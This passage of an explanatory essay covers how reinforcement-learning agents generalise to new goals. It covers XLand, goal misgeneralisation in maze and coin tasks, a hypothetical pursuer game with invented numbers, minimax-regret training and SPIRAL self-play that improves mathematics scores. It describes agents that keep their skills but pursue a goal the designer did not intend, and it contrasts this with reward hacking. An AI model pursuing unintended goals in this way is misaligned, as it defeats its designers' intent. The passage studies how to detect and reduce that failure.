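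These games combined familiar relations in new ways. "Touch" in the pursuit game would be close to XLand's "near", but "touch slowly" depends on speed, which none of these relations describes. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can handle new goals built from relations it has practised, but it provides little evidence about goals that require a new relation.

### Skills that carry over to the wrong goal

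An agent can keep its skills in a new situation and use them to pursue something the designer didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent can no longer do anything useful. An agent meets their formal test if it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a policy that optimises nothing.

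| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Reach cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Only a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem about 89% of the time |
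| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The reward was correct throughout in the coin, cheese and chest tasks, so the problem differs from reward hacking, and inspecting the reward function would not have revealed it. In the coin task, the coin was always the only source of reward, but running to the right earned just as much in training and seems to have been easier to learn.

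All four tasks have a single player, but a fixed win condition can hide the same failure in a game with opponents. Suppose the pursuer in the pursuit game wins by catching a red evader, while catching a blue one ends the episode without a reward. In training, the red evader is always slower. The table uses invented numbers to compare a pursuer that has learned to catch the red evader with one that has learned to catch the slower evader.

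| What the pursuer learned | Red is slower: catches red | Red is faster: catches red | Red is faster: catches blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the red evader | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Catch the slower evader | 90% | 5% | 85% |

The training win rate cannot distinguish the two pursuers, however many episodes the designer runs. When red becomes the faster evader, the second pursuer's win rate falls to 5%. This would look like a loss of skill without the last column, which shows that the pursuer can still chase and catch perfectly well. Logs should therefore record what an agent achieved in a failed episode, as well as the failure.

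Adding a goal input would not help if the win condition never varied during training. If the input reads "catch red" in every training episode, the pursuer can learn to win without using it and may ignore the instruction "catch blue" when tested. XLand's agents had to use their goal input because the goal kept changing.

More varied training can reduce the problem. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin. How much variety is needed depends on the task. In the maze, the agent still used the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared across a fairly large region during training.

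*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes how much weight training gives to rare situations. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn in a situation and what the agent earns. Suppose red is the faster evader in 1% of training episodes. Chasing the slower evader in those episodes lowers the average win rate by only 0.01 × 55, or about half a percentage point, so training could easily fail to correct it. But the regret in those episodes is at least 55 points, so a method that minimises the largest regret must account for them.

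The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied levels still produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that choose levels by estimated regret were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest expected regret. These methods are also limited to the levels that the designer's generator can produce, so if it never produces a fast red evader, no weighting of the levels will reveal the mistake.

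### From games to mathematics: SPIRAL

The largest change of goal is from winning games to solving unrelated problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a small version of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides and received +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. The researchers then tested it on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, without training it on any of the benchmark problems.

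The table gives the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's poker games | 37.4% |
| Imitating a larger model's games of all three kinds | 39.7% |
| Self-play on poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |

Self-play on all three games raised the average by 10.5 percentage points. Imitating 25,000 recorded games, without self-play, achieved a little over half of that gain. Training on poker alone produced most of the improvement, so these results only weakly support the idea that several games are needed. The average also gives short tests the same weight as long ones. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain there is about three more correct answers.

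The gains varied by model. A larger version of Qwen3 gained 10.1 points and another base model gained 8.0, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from learning to write organised answers, which other training could also teach.

Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning against fixed opponents did worse than self-play. This comparison is closer than the one with imitation, because both agents learn from winning and losing, but it still doesn't show that the contest itself improves reasoning. A further control could use the same games and amount of training but assign wins and losses at random. If mathematics scores rose just as much, winning would not be the cause.

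The method also adjusts the reward by subtracting the average result for each game and role before updating the model. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage, so a win in that role is weaker evidence of good play. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

### What a full test of the win condition would need

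None of these experiments trains agents under each of two success conditions and then tests them under the other. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* comes closest, but it trains agents under only one of the two conditions. Eddy and colleagues compared two capture conditions for spacecraft, but their pursuers did not learn. It is therefore still largely unknown how much the choice of success condition affects a pursuer's learned behavior rather than just its score.

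A full study would keep the map, rules, payoffs and amount of training the same and vary only the success condition. It would train several pursuers under each of two conditions and test them all against frozen evaders trained under both. With five pursuers per condition, two sets of evaders and two tests, running 1,000 episodes per combination would take 40,000 episodes in total. For a small simulated chase, training the pursuers would take far more compute than testing them.

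The study should also record the speed of every contact, because a pursuer that touches the evader too fast and one that never reaches it fail the "touch slowly" test for different reasons. A short period of retraining under the new condition would show how much of the old skill is reusable. If the pursuer trained on "touch" needs much less training to learn to brake than a new pursuer needs to learn the whole task, most of its skill has carried over. Finally, training a pursuer on both conditions, with the current one as an input, would show whether one policy can handle both conditions.
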